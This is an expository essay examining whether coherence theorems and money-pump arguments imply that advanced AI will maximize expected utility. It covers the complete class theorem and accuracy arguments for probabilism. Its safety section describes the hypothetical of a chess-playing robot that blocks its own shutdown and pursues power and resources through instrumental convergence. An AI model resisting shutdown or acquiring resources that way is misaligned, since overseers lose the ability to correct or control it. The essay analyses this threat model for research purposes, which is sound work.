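# The structural assumptions behind coherence arguments about advanced AI agents

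## What do coherence arguments claim about advanced AI?

Coherence arguments come from decision theory and philosophy. They start from the modest premise that a competent agent avoids losses it could have foreseen, and conclude that the agent's beliefs and preferences must have a particular mathematical structure. Since about 2007, writers on AI risk have applied these arguments to future AI systems. They argue that a sufficiently capable AI will behave as if it maximizes expected utility (roughly, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by likelihood), because any other agent is open to sure losses.

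Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gives the usual illustration in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A customer prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She has ten pennies and is about to receive a slice of mushroom, but she pays one penny to get pineapple instead. The waiter then offers to replace the pineapple with onion, and then the onion with mushroom, both for free, and she accepts each time. She is back to mushroom but has only nine pennies. Her preferences haven't changed, so she will accept the same three offers again, and after ten rounds she has a slice of mushroom pizza and no money.

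Decision theorists call such a series of trades a money pump. The customer has followed a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect she cares about and better in none. She could have refused to trade and kept the slice and the ten pennies. She lost money because her preferences form a cycle. Any of the six ways to rank three toppings without ties would have prevented the loss, so the example doesn't show that onion is better than pineapple.

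### Expected utility and the four axioms

A ranking is enough for choosing pizza, but when outcomes are uncertain, an agent also has to weigh how good each outcome is against how likely it is. Expected utility is the standard way to do this. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, someone values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. A stranger offers them a fair coin flip in exchange for one apple. They get one orange on heads and three plums on tails. The expected utility of the trade is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. Keeping the apple is worth 1, so the trade is better.

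The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the general formula:

EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(s, a)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world, s. Cr(s) is the agent's credence in s, its degree of belief expressed as a number, and U(s, a) is the utility of what happens if the agent does a in state s. Utility is different from money, since five million dollars may improve a person's life by much less than five times what one million would.

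In this literature, an agent is an expected-utility maximizer in an "as if" sense if an observer can represent its choices as picking the option with the highest expected utility, whatever happens inside it. Yudkowsky gives the example of a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants to save as many lives as a fixed budget allows and may find it taboo to put a price on a life. Suppose Robert funds everything that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects everything that costs more than $600,000, and no option falls in between. An observer can describe his choices as putting a price of $510,000 on a life, or equally well $590,000, even if he has no such figure in mind.

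In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which agents fit that description. Write A ≽ B when the agent likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B when it strictly prefers A, and pA + (1−p)C for a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Their theorem has four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: for all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can rank any two options, ties included.
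- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The pizza customer violates this one.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who prefers an orange to an apple also prefers a coin flip between an orange and a plum to a coin flip between an apple and a plum.
- Preference continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C. Someone who prefers a holiday to an evening at home, and the evening at home to a broken leg, will risk the leg for the holiday if the risk is small enough, and will stay at home if it is large enough.

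An agent satisfies all four conditions exactly when some function u assigns each outcome a number such that the agent weakly prefers gamble L to gamble M if and only if the expected value of u is at least as high for L as for M. The agent's preferences determine these numbers except for the choice of zero and unit, which is arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

This theorem does not involve pennies or losses. To show that an agent that avoids sure loss must satisfy the axioms, a defender of the coherence argument needs something like the pizza story for each axiom, and much of the dispute is about whether those stories exist.

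### How the argument reached AI

The AI version begins with Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company was working on software that could improve itself. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) conceded that it is hard to show that an AI with a complicated history will obey somebody's list of axioms. He thought a much stronger argument was that disobeying them harms the agent. He therefore recast the axioms in terms of "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards. His example was a driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so drives in circles.

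Omohundro argued that many animals survive with vulnerabilities because evolution removes only the irrationalities that their actual surroundings punish. He recalled a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper every day for a month, and whose ancestors had not lived among shiny bumpers. A self-improving machine, he argued, would instead examine itself for weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet and repair them. *The basic AI drives* (2008) extended this conclusion to sufficiently advanced systems of any design. In a talk on that paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said that the machine has an incentive to remove its irrationalities if doing so does not take too many resources. Critics have since returned to that condition.

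Yudkowsky's version depends less on self-modification. He argued that whatever process makes an AI powerful will also have removed the blunders that humans can spot. He accepted that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but held that a very advanced AI would still look coherent to us because we could not find the places where it goes in circles. His claim is therefore partly about what humans can detect. *Coherence theorems*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, makes nearly the same point. Yudkowsky also granted that the pizza and fruit examples are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and he pointed to a list of mathematical results for the theorems themselves, though what those results prove is disputed.

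Newcomers to the subject still learn this argument. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey meant to recruit other mathematicians, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) presents the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as the classical "coherence theorem" and then asks why anyone should expect real agents to fit it. Levine answers that competition may, over time, select for agents that look like maximizers, because an agent with intransitive preferences pays to trade around a cycle and ends up poorer. Levine adds that reinforcement learning, the dominant method for training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward and so builds in an explicit objective. Levine is cautious about both points, considering the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback and noting that agents trained on a reward often do not end up pursuing it.

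Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Levine reach nearly the same conclusion, but they differ on what creates the pressure toward coherence. Omohundro attributes it to the machine's repairs to itself, Yudkowsky to any sufficiently strong optimizing process, and Levine to competition and training.

### Three premises

Bales breaks the argument into named premises. Exploitability is the premise that an agent violating any of the four axioms will accept some series of trades that guarantees it a loss. Avoidance is the premise that advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way, since people will put great effort into making it competent and exploitability gets in the way of competence. If both hold, advanced AI satisfies the axioms and, by the theorem, acts as if it maximizes expected utility. Bales then adds Informativeness, the premise that knowing this helps us predict what the AI will do. The derivation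 does not need Informativeness, but without it the conclusion would be of little use.

Bales rejects all three as stated. Nobody has found a money pump that guarantees a loss for an agent whose preferences violate continuity. Full immunity to exploitation may not be worth what an AI would have to give up for it. And with enough freedom in choosing the utility function, an observer can describe any behavior as maximizing something. Bales still thinks that weaker versions may survive, and many defenders only ever argued for a weaker version. Katja Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) describes a pressure toward coherence, which may be too weak to matter in a given case. This pressure acts on an AI only if the AI has preferences, can detect the flaw in them, stands to lose enough to care, and can change them.

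It matters how strong a claim coherence arguments are taken to make. *There are no coherence theorems*, which Elliott Thornley posted as EJT in 2023, argues that the premise about exploitability is false. Some commenters replied that almost nobody believes the coherence argument proves anything about every advanced AI. Thornley answered that the post targeted a narrower claim, namely that any agent other than an expected-utility maximizer will follow a dominated strategy in at least one situation. Even a mild prediction about AI needs some support of that kind if it rests on coherence.

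### Why it matters for safety

The worry is that expected-utility maximizers tend to resist being switched off and to acquire resources. Omohundro's example was a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. Suppose its operator is about to switch it off, and it has a way of blocking the switch that works one time in ten. If it expects to win 900 more games by staying on and none if it is switched off, trying to block the switch yields 0.1 × 900 = 90 expected wins, compared with zero for doing nothing. A maximizer would therefore try, even though no one programmed it to preserve itself. Similar calculations favor acquiring money, computing power and raw materials, because these help with almost any goal. Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for this general pattern, in which very different final goals make the same intermediate goals worth pursuing.

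According to EJT, writers on AI safety usually infer from coherence that advanced AI agents will appear goal-directed, seek power and resources, and resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals. AI Impacts defines goal-directed behavior as consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely.

The chess example also shows how much the robot's behavior depends on its goal. A robot whose utility function gave the highest value to a prompt shutdown would be just as coherent, and would switch itself off. The argument that advanced AI is dangerous therefore needs other premises besides coherence, and the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) lists two in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Developers would have to be unable to tell, before deployment, whether they had trained a system not to seek power, and a superhuman system that still tended to seek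 it would have to be a danger to humanity. Tarsney calls expected-utility maximization the standard assumption about instrumental rationality in AI safety research and adopts it for the paper's own results, but says in a footnote that the coherence argument for it is unconvincing. If Tarsney is right about that, much of the formal work on power-seeking relies on an assumption that needs a different defense.

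### Structural assumptions

In the pizza example, the money pump works only if the customer compares just the two slices in front of her at each step. If she keeps all three preferences but considers the evening as a whole, she can pay her penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, which she likes better, and refuse every later swap. She will then turn down an onion slice that she prefers to pineapple, which is odd, but she won't pay to end up with mushroom again. The pump also depends on the mushroom slice at the end being the same outcome as the mushroom slice at the beginning.

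These are structural assumptions, which are premises about the form of preferences, beliefs, scores or choice situations rather than about what the agent wants or believes. The four axioms are structural too, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which uses them to test language models, calls them "structural consistency conditions". The axioms are stated explicitly, but premises about how the agent approaches a series of choices are easier to miss.

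Formal epistemologists, who study belief with mathematical tools, have long practice in finding such premises. They ask why rational credences should obey the axioms of probability, a view known as probabilism. One answer is a betting argument similar to the money pump. Someone with credence 0.6 in heads and 0.7 in tails, to use Yudkowsky's numbers, will trade an apple for 0.8 of an apple however the coin lands, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04. Philosophers call a set of bets a Dutch book when each bet is acceptable at the agent's own credences but the set loses money whatever happens. Another answer relies on accuracy instead of betting losses, using a scoring rule that grades credences by how close they come to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* recounts that the philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998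 that, under certain conditions on the grading, for any credences that break the probability axioms, some credences that obey them do better in every possible state.

Much of the argument depends on the "certain conditions". Richard Pettigrew, in *Accuracy-First Epistemology without Additivity*, names three on which the best existing accuracy arguments relied: additivity, continuity and strict propriety. Additivity means that the total score is the sum of a score for each proposition. It is a case of separability, the assumption that the values of the parts, each assessed on its own, determine the value of the whole. Continuity means that small changes in credence produce only small changes in score. Strict propriety means that when expected scores are calculated using any probability function, that function has a better expected score than every alternative.

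Separability and continuity closely resemble two of the four axioms. Separability resembles independence, which lets an agent assess one branch of a gamble without looking at the others. *Separability assumptions in scoring-rule-based arguments for probabilism*, by Lara Buchak and Branden Fitelson, opens with the decision-theoretic case, in which an agent values a gamble across different states. Preference continuity rules out sudden jumps in how an agent responds to risk, much as score continuity rules them out in grades. Propriety has no counterpart among the axioms, because it is a condition on the scoring rule and the axioms are conditions on the agent.

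## Does any theorem lead from avoiding sure loss to maximizing expected utility?

Thornley, posting as EJT, looked up the theorems that Yudkowsky and other writers on AI risk usually cite. He correctly concluded that none of them shows that every agent either acts as an expected-utility maximizer or follows a dominated strategy in at least one situation. The complete class theorem comes close but does not prove this.

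### Representation and dominance

A representation theorem connects conditions on an agent's preferences or beliefs with a mathematical description of them. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is the standard example. If an agent breaks one of the theorem's axioms, no utility function describes its preferences, but the agent doesn't necessarily lose anything.

A dominance theorem connects a defect with a loss. It shows that any agent with the defect has an alternative that is at least as good in every case and better in some. A coherence argument needs a dominance theorem in which the defect is any departure at all from expected-utility maximization. Here are the six results in Thornley's survey, sorted by kind:

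| Theorem | Starting point | Result | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann–Morgenstern | Axioms on preferences among gambles with known probabilities | A utility function | Representation |
| Savage | Axioms on preferences among acts, with no probabilities supplied | A utility function and probabilities | Representation |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Axioms on preferences among propositions | A utility function and probabilities | Representation |
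| Cox | Axioms on degrees of belief | Degrees of belief with the structure of probabilities | Representation (beliefs only) |
| Dutch book | Credences that break the probability axioms, or a nonstandard rule for updating them | Bets that together lose whatever happens | Dominance (beliefs only) |
| Complete class | Complete and transitive preferences, with a numerical loss in each state | Every undominated policy minimizes expected loss for some probabilities | Dominance |

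The Dutch book result for credences, which goes back to Bruno de Finetti, concerns sure losses. But someone whose credences satisfy the probability axioms can still have circular preferences, for example about pizza.

Representation theorems have other uses. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) grades language models using results about which choices some consistent objective could explain. It gives each model a penalty, which is zero when such an objective exists. A positive penalty shows that a model's choices are inconsistent, but not that the model loses anything as a result. The paper also notes that coherence doesn't restrict which objective explains the behavior.

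Thornley traces the belief in a general dominance theorem to Omohundro's 2007 argument from vulnerabilities. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness, and so treated preferences without cycles as if they were a full ranking. Omohundro also overlooked continuity. He modeled his argument about gambles on a 1987 paper by Green, which assumes every axiom except independence. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives a money pump for each of the four axioms. His pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, and he intends them to show what rationality requires, not what advanced AI will do.

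Thornley's list omits Peter Hammond's 1988 paper *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, which derives expected utility from premises about how an agent's choices in different decision trees fit together. A decision tree has branches for the agent's choices, for chance events and for facts the agent is unsure of. Under Hammond's premises, roughly, what the agent does at a branching point depends only on what it can still reach from there. His theorems do lead to expected utility, but they start from consistency across trees, not from avoiding loss. Thornley rejects a closely related premise for AI agents.

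### The complete class theorem

Abraham Wald proved the first complete class theorems while founding statistical decision theory. The idea is easiest to see in a small example.

A driver has to deliver a parcel. She knows that either the bridge or the tunnel has closed, but not which. If she heads for the tunnel (option a), she loses no time if the bridge is the closed one and four hours if the tunnel is. Heading for the bridge (option b) has the opposite results. A country road (option c) costs her three hours either way. With the loss if the bridge is closed written first, the options are:

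a = (0, 4), b = (4, 0), c = (3, 3)

Neither a nor b dominates c, the country road, because each causes a longer delay than c in one of the two states. Yet c is not the best choice under any probabilities. If p is the probability that the bridge is closed, the expected delay is 4(1 − p) hours for a, 4p for b and 3 for c. For any p, at least one of a and b has an expected delay of two hours or less. If these are the only options, a driver who takes the country road fails to minimize expected loss even though her strategy is undominated.

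Suppose she tosses a fair coin to choose between the tunnel and the bridge. Her average delay is two hours whether the bridge or the tunnel is closed, so the coin toss has losses (2, 2), which dominate (3, 3). A biased coin also dominates (3, 3) if it sends her to the tunnel between a quarter and three quarters of the time. *Complete Class* (abramdemski, 2018) gives a similar example with options worth (1, 10), (10, 1) and (2, 2), where higher numbers are better.

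The theorem therefore needs a convex set of options, meaning one that contains every random mixture of its members. Suppose there are finitely many states, and write R(s, d) for the average loss from option d in state s. Option d dominates option e if R(s, d) ≤ R(s, e) in every state and R(s, d) < R(s, e) in at least one. An option is admissible if no available option dominates it. A prior π gives each state a probability π(s), and the expected loss of d under that prior is Σ π(s) × R(s, d). Then:

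- If π gives every state a positive probability, any option with the lowest expected loss under π is admissible.
- If the set of options is convex, every admissible option has the lowest expected loss under some prior, which may give some states probability zero.
- If the set consists of all mixtures of a finite list of options, every admissible option has the lowest expected loss under some prior that gives every state a positive probability.

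The first statement holds because switching to a dominating option would reduce the loss in some state with positive probability and increase it in none. The expected loss would then fall, which is impossible if it was already the lowest available.

For the second statement, we can plot each option as a point with one coordinate per state. The points that would dominate an admissible option lie below it and to its left, and no available option lies there. Because the set of options is convex, a straight line (with more than two states, a plane or its equivalent) can separate it from that region. The line's coefficients, rescaled to sum to one, are the prior. In the driver's case, the line through a and b is x + y = 4. Its coefficients are equal, so the prior is one half for each state. The country road lies above the line, since 3 + 3 = 6.

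*Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) quotes the third statement from a textbook. Together with the first, it means that for a finite list of options and their mixtures, the admissible options are exactly those that minimize expected loss under a prior that gives every state positive probability. These options form a "complete class", meaning that each option outside the class is dominated by one inside it.

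### When the prior must rule nothing out

The probabilities must all be positive because an option that minimizes expected loss under a prior with a zero in it can still be dominated. Suppose the driver is certain that the bridge is closed. Option a then has an expected loss of zero, but so does a slower approach to the tunnel with losses (0, 5), because she gives no weight to the second state. The slower approach therefore minimizes expected loss even though option a dominates it.

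On the other hand, requiring positive probabilities everywhere can exclude admissible options when the list of options is infinite. jessicata, a commenter on abramdemski's post, gave an example in which a forecaster reports a probability r that a coin will land heads. In the usual form of the scoring rule, the forecaster loses (1 − r)² on heads and r² on tails. Always reporting zero is admissible, since any other report loses something on tails. But under this rule the best report is the forecaster's own probability, so zero is best only for someone who gives heads zero probability. If the forecaster may report only whole percentages, the list is finite and the problem disappears, because zero is then the best report for anyone who puts the probability of heads below half a percent.

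In response, abramdemski changed the theorem in the post to allow any prior. The original condition was correct for the finite case the post covers, and under the new version the driver's (0, 5) option wrongly counts as admissible. Thornley's summary of the theorem requires positive probabilities, so it is accurate for finite lists and their mixtures but not in general.

Duanmu and colleagues explain that when the set of states is infinite, the classical theorems need strong assumptions about compactness (roughly, that the limit of a series of options is itself an option) and continuity, and that counterexamples exist without them. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) notes that procedures that minimize expected loss generally don't form a complete class in noncompact settings. Duanmu and colleagues recover the link between admissibility and minimizing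 expected loss by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. With these, every admissible procedure in a convex set minimizes expected loss among the ordinary procedures. This is a strong result, but an agent whose prior includes infinitesimals maximizes expected utility only in an extended sense.

### What goes in at the start

The coin toss beats the country road on average, but half the time the driver chooses the closed route and loses four hours instead of three. If the parcel contains medicine that spoils after three and a half hours, she has good reason to prefer the country road.

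A defender of the theorem can fairly reply that losses should measure how much a delay matters to the traveler, not how many hours it lasts. If a four-hour delay counts as a loss of 10, the coin toss has losses (5, 5), and the country road is the best choice when the two closures are equally likely. But then the numbers already describe how she weighs risks when the odds are known, and the usual way to obtain such numbers is through the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which requires all four of its axioms. The complete class theorem therefore starts with expected utility for known odds and extends it to states whose probabilities aren't given.

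abramdemski recognizes this and sketches a way around it, which is to treat the result of the coin toss as part of the state. There are then four states, one for each combination of closed route and coin result. If heads means the tunnel, the coin plan has losses (0, 4, 4, 0) and the country road has (3, 3, 3, 3). Neither dominates the other, so some further premise has to rule out the country road. The sketch relies at this point on a theorem by Marcus Pivato about separable preferences, which brings back separability as an assumption.

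The list of states also has to be fixed. In abramdemski's setup, the agent knows what each option leads to in each state and is unsure only about which state is actual. If heavy traffic closes tunnels, the driver's own choice may help determine the state, and comparing her options state by state can mislead her.

The theorem's reach also depends on how much of an agent's life counts as one decision. Suppose the same route is closed on Monday and Tuesday. Each pair below gives the hours a driver loses if that route is the bridge and if it is not. On Monday she chooses (0, 3) over (1, 0), and on Tuesday she chooses (3, 0) over (0, 1). Neither choice is dominated on its own day. Monday's makes sense if the bridge is closed with probability at least 3/4, and Tuesday's if that probability is at most 1/4. Over the two days she loses three hours whatever happens, and with the opposite choices she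 would have lost only one. The theorem rules out her choices only if both days belong to a single problem and their losses add up. It applies to whole policies, and it provides no single prior for choices that an agent makes separately.

Thornley's main objection concerns completeness and transitivity. Suppose the driver also cares about damage to the parcel and has no exchange rate between damage and delay. She may have no preference between a late parcel and a scratched one, and still have none if the late parcel arrives five minutes earlier. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Her loss in each state then can't be expressed as a single number. Without those numbers, we can't plot the points that the separating line and the prior depend on.

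Part of the geometric argument still works if delay and damage each have their own numerical scale. Every combination of a state and a scale can then have its own coordinate, and the same argument shows that an undominated plan minimizes some weighted sum of all the coordinates. abramdemski uses this flexibility to reinterpret the states as people, which turns the theorem into an argument for utilitarianism. In the driver's case, an observer can find weights that fit any one of her undominated plans, even though her preferences are incomplete. But the weights may be different for the next plan, and the observer learns them only after seeing what she chose. In the comments, jessicata made the related point that such weights rationalize an outcome and needn't be how anyone arrived at it. jessicata also considers this a criticism of Bayesianism.

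### Can money pumps fill the gap?

Yudkowsky replied in the comments under EJT's post that the missing premises are easy to supply. A trader can money-pump an agent with circular preferences, which gives transitivity. If an agent can't compare two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction completes a pump, which gives completeness. He concluded that adding the complete class theorem produces at least one coherence theorem.

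The plan is reasonable, but it depends on whether the money pumps work. Thornley argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid every pump for completeness by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. The objection to the pump for transitivity is that it only rules out cycles. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C but have no preference between A and C, which violates transitivity without forming a cycle.

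One commenter showed that an agent of this type loses money if it is exactly indifferent between A and C. It starts with C, pays a dollar for B and another dollar for A, and then trades A for C plus one dollar, which leaves it with C and one dollar less than it started with. Thornley agreed but pointed out that the argument doesn't cover an agent with a preferential gap between A and C, because an extra dollar may not be enough to make that agent prefer C to A.

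Another commenter proposed a pump for that agent too. Given a choice between A and C, the agent might take C. It would then pay a penny to trade up to B and another to trade up to A, which it could have had for free. Thornley replied that an agent that knows about the later offers will see where C leads and choose A at once. The commenter pointed out the odd consequence that such an agent would even pay a penny to take A immediately, although it might happily have picked C if no further trades were on offer, so it would be paying to avoid having more options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but noted that the agent never settles for something it likes less than another available option.

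But in the answer about foresight, Thornley also admitted to having become less confident that an advanced AI would know its trades in advance, and accepted that the pump seems to work if the AI doesn't. On that view, there may be reason to expect transitive preferences after all. Whether Yudkowsky's repair succeeds therefore depends on what an agent can foresee and on whether its past choices affect its present ones, and the complete class theorem doesn't bear on either question.

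### What remains once the wording is settled

Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, called the title of Thornley's post plainly wrong. Habryka uses "coherence theorem" loosely for any result showing that an agent that follows certain principles must have a certain property, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem qualifies by that standard. He compared the title to announcing that there are no voting impossibility theorems on the grounds that the assumptions of Arrow's theorem, the most famous of them, don't always hold. Arbital also uses a broader notion, on which an agent executes dominated strategies if its behavior doesn't fit "some consistent global preference ordering", and having such an ordering requires much less than maximizing expected utility.

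Thornley was happy to let others define the term as they liked, because the coherence argument still needs a premise that none of these theorems supplies. That answer seems right. Defenders can fairly say that plain-English summaries of theorems always leave out some conditions, which is harmless when everyone accepts them, but here the omitted conditions include completeness and transitivity, two of the four axioms the argument was supposed to establish. Habryka also said that completeness seems quite reasonable and asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system without it, which is a substantive challenge that defining the term does not settle.

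Thornley and several commenters also disagreed about whether incomplete preferences would make any visible difference. The commenters argued that decision theory concerns only behavior, and that an agent that always acts consistently with its past choices will, after enough of them, look as if it had complete preferences. Thornley agreed that this would happen after a wide enough variety of decisions, but said that it might take a very long time or never happen. Another commenter conjectured that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences behaves as if it rolled a die to pick a utility function before each game and then played to maximize it. Thornley thought this roughly matched a published theorem. If the conjecture is correct, such an agent looks like a maximizer within each game, but its goal can change from one game to the next.

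Newer theorems have the same problem with their starting point. *A simple toy coherence theorem* deals with an agent in a world without chance, where each action fully determines the next state and only the state at a fixed final time has any value. One commenter thought the theorem looked right but objected that it assumes from the outset that outcomes have utilities. The commenter also complained that people switch between the claim that an agent can be represented as maximizing some utility function, which is hard to dispute, and the claim that it will look like a maximizer internally, or relative to some limited set of resources, in a way that makes it frightening. The commenter asked why building a superintelligence should produce the frightening kind of agent, and the complete class theorem gives no reason to think that it would.

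## What does the accuracy argument for probabilities have to assume?

Money pumps and the complete class theorem concern practical losses, such as money or time. In James Joyce's 1998 accuracy argument, the loss is distance from the truth. Joyce presented it as a case for probabilism that doesn't depend on bets or other practical stakes.

### Grading credences

The argument needs a way to measure distance from the truth, and the usual one comes from weather forecasting. John Norton (2021) recounts in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* that in 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier wanted to stop forecasters from distorting their forecasts to improve their ratings. Brier's penalties, which jessicata's coin example also uses, are (1 − x)² for credence x in a true proposition and x² for credence x in a false one. The Brier score is the sum of these penalties, and lower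 scores are better.

Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in a proposition A and also 0.6 in its negation. Their score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether A is true or false. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 in both cases, and since a lower score means greater accuracy, they are always more accurate than the first pair.

We can see why by plotting the credence in A on the horizontal axis and the credence in not-A on the vertical axis. The perfect credences are (1, 0) if A is true and (0, 1) if it is false, and the Brier score is the squared distance to the true corner. Statisticians call credences coherent when they obey the probability axioms. Coherent pairs add up to 1, so they lie on the line between the two corners. The shortest path from (0.6, 0.6) to that line meets it at a right angle at (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either corner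 is the squared distance to (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.02, plus the squared distance from there to the corner, which is 0.50. The incoherent pair (0.6, 0.6) therefore scores 0.02 higher than the coherent pair (0.5, 0.5), whether A is true or false.

Yudkowsky's example of credence 0.6 in heads and 0.7 in tails works the same way. The nearest coherent pair is 0.45 and 0.55, and moving there lowers the score by 0.045 however the coin lands. If someone's credences are already on the line, no change can lower the score both ways the coin could land, because any credences closer to one corner are farther from the other.

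The same thing happens with propositions related in other ways. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give an example with two events, the first of which can't happen without the second, such as rain tomorrow morning and rain tomorrow. Credences of 0.95 and 0.55 are incoherent, since rain tomorrow morning can't be likelier than rain tomorrow. They score 0.205 if it rains in the morning, 1.105 if it rains only later and 1.205 if it stays dry. Credences of 0.6 and 0.9 score 0.17, 0.37 and 1.17, which is better in all three cases.

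The argument also needs a premise connecting these scores with rationality. Joyce's premise is that credences are irrational if some alternative is certain to be more accurate. Pettigrew (2018), in *Replies to commentators on Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, discusses a game called Name Your Fortune, which shows why this is too simple. The player receives whatever amount she names, so every answer is worse than some larger one, yet it seems wrong to call every answer irrational. The argument therefore also has to show that no alternative is certain to be more accurate than coherent credences. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued that this must be shown, and the theorem below shows it.

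### From one score to many

If the argument worked only for the Brier score, its defenders would have to justify using that score. Joyce therefore listed six conditions on measures of inaccuracy and proved the result for every measure that meets them. Weak Convexity requires that if two sets of credences have the same score in some state, the set halfway between them scores better there. Symmetry requires the scores along the line between two such sets to be symmetric about that halfway point. Norton points out that among versions of the Brier score with different exponents, Symmetry allows only the exponent 2. By 2009 Joyce had conceded that the six conditions were "not all well justified".

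Pettigrew considers the 2009 theorem of Predd and colleagues a better foundation. It requires additivity, score continuity and strict propriety, the three conditions Pettigrew named. Because the score is a sum, we can state strict propriety for one proposition at a time. If s(1, x) is the penalty on credence x in a true proposition and s(0, x) is the penalty on credence x in a false one, then for every probability p, the expected penalty p × s(1, x) + (1 − p) × s(0, x) must be lowest only at x = p.

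Given these conditions and a finite list of propositions, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that scores better in every possible state, and no coherent set has an alternative that scores at least as well in every state.

Strict propriety is the least familiar of the three. Under the Brier score, someone who has credence 0.6 in a proposition and reports 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If she reported 0.65 instead, she would expect a higher penalty of 0.6 × 0.35² + 0.4 × 0.65² = 0.2425. For someone with credence p who reports x, the expected penalty p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² has the slope 2(x − p), so it falls until x reaches p and rises after that, which removes the incentive to report anything other than her actual credence.

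The proof extends the right-angle argument. Predd and colleagues show that each scoring rule of this kind corresponds to a generalized measure of distance called a Bregman divergence. In place of Pythagoras's theorem, the proof uses an inequality that these distances satisfy. The distance from the truth to the incoherent credences is at least the distance from the truth to the nearest coherent ones, plus a positive amount that is the same in every state.

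### Does the score have to be a sum?

Pettigrew notes that Predd and colleagues thought of scores as losses. If each additional unit of loss matters equally, it is natural to add them up. It is less clear that inaccuracy works this way. Norton compares someone with five inaccuracies of 0.1 each to someone with four of 0.01 and one of 0.46. Both sets total 0.5, so an additive rule counts them as equally bad, but one could reasonably think a single large error is worse than several small ones, or the reverse.

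Buchak and Fitelson's *Separability assumptions in scoring-rule-based arguments for probabilism* approaches the issue from decision theory. When an agent values a gamble by summing expected utility over states, each outcome's contribution doesn't depend on the outcomes in other states. An additive scoring rule is similar because the penalty for one credence doesn't depend on the other credences. A gambler who cares about the gap between her best and worst outcomes will object to summing utilities this way, just as someone who cares about how her errors are distributed will object to summing penalties.

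In *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, Alexander Pruss describes a problem for additive rules in which two people guess Bob's age. Alice has credence 0.9 that he is 77 and 0.1 that he is 78. Darin has credence 0.9 that he is 27 and 0.1 that he is 28. Each gives every other single age zero, and they agree on every proposition that covers more than one age, such as that he is under 40. Their credences are incoherent, but the accuracy argument has to grade incoherent credences too. If Bob is 76, Alice seems closer to the truth, and if he is 26, Darin does. But the two differ only on the ages 27, 28, 77 and 78, and all four are wrong in both cases. Under an additive rule, the difference between their scores must therefore be the same in both cases, so no such rule can score Alice as more accurate when Bob is 76 and Darin as more accurate when he is 26.

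Pettigrew once defended additivity by arguing that a person's credences are a loose collection and not a single unified state. Pettigrew also suggested that if someone did care about a feature of the whole collection, an additive score might reward it anyway. For example, suppose A and B are both true. Credences of 0.4 and 0.8 have a Brier score of 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40, while credences of 0.6 in each, the average, have a better score of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, since lower is better. The Brier score thus favors equal credences in propositions with the same truth value, although it is calculated separately for each proposition and then summed. Pettigrew later called the general presumption that additive scores reward such features a "flimsy basis" for an argument, because nobody had systematically examined which features of the whole might matter.

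Pettigrew's solution was to remove additivity from the theorem. The claim was correct but the proof wasn't, and Nielsen, in *On the Best Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, published a correct one in 2022. Both start from the same idea. Take an incoherent set of credences c. For each coherent set p, use the probabilities in p to calculate the expected score of c and the expected score of p itself, and subtract the second from the first. Strict propriety guarantees that this gap is positive. Now find the coherent set p* with the smallest gap. Shifting p* slightly toward certainty about any one state can't shrink the gap further, and Nielsen shows algebraically that, in every state,

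score of p* ≤ score of c − smallest gap

If the probability of A is p, credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A have an expected Brier score of 0.52, whatever the value of p. The coherent credences p and 1 − p have an expected score of 2p(1 − p). The difference, 0.52 − 2p(1 − p), is smallest at p = 0.5, where the coherent credences score 0.50 and the difference is 0.02.

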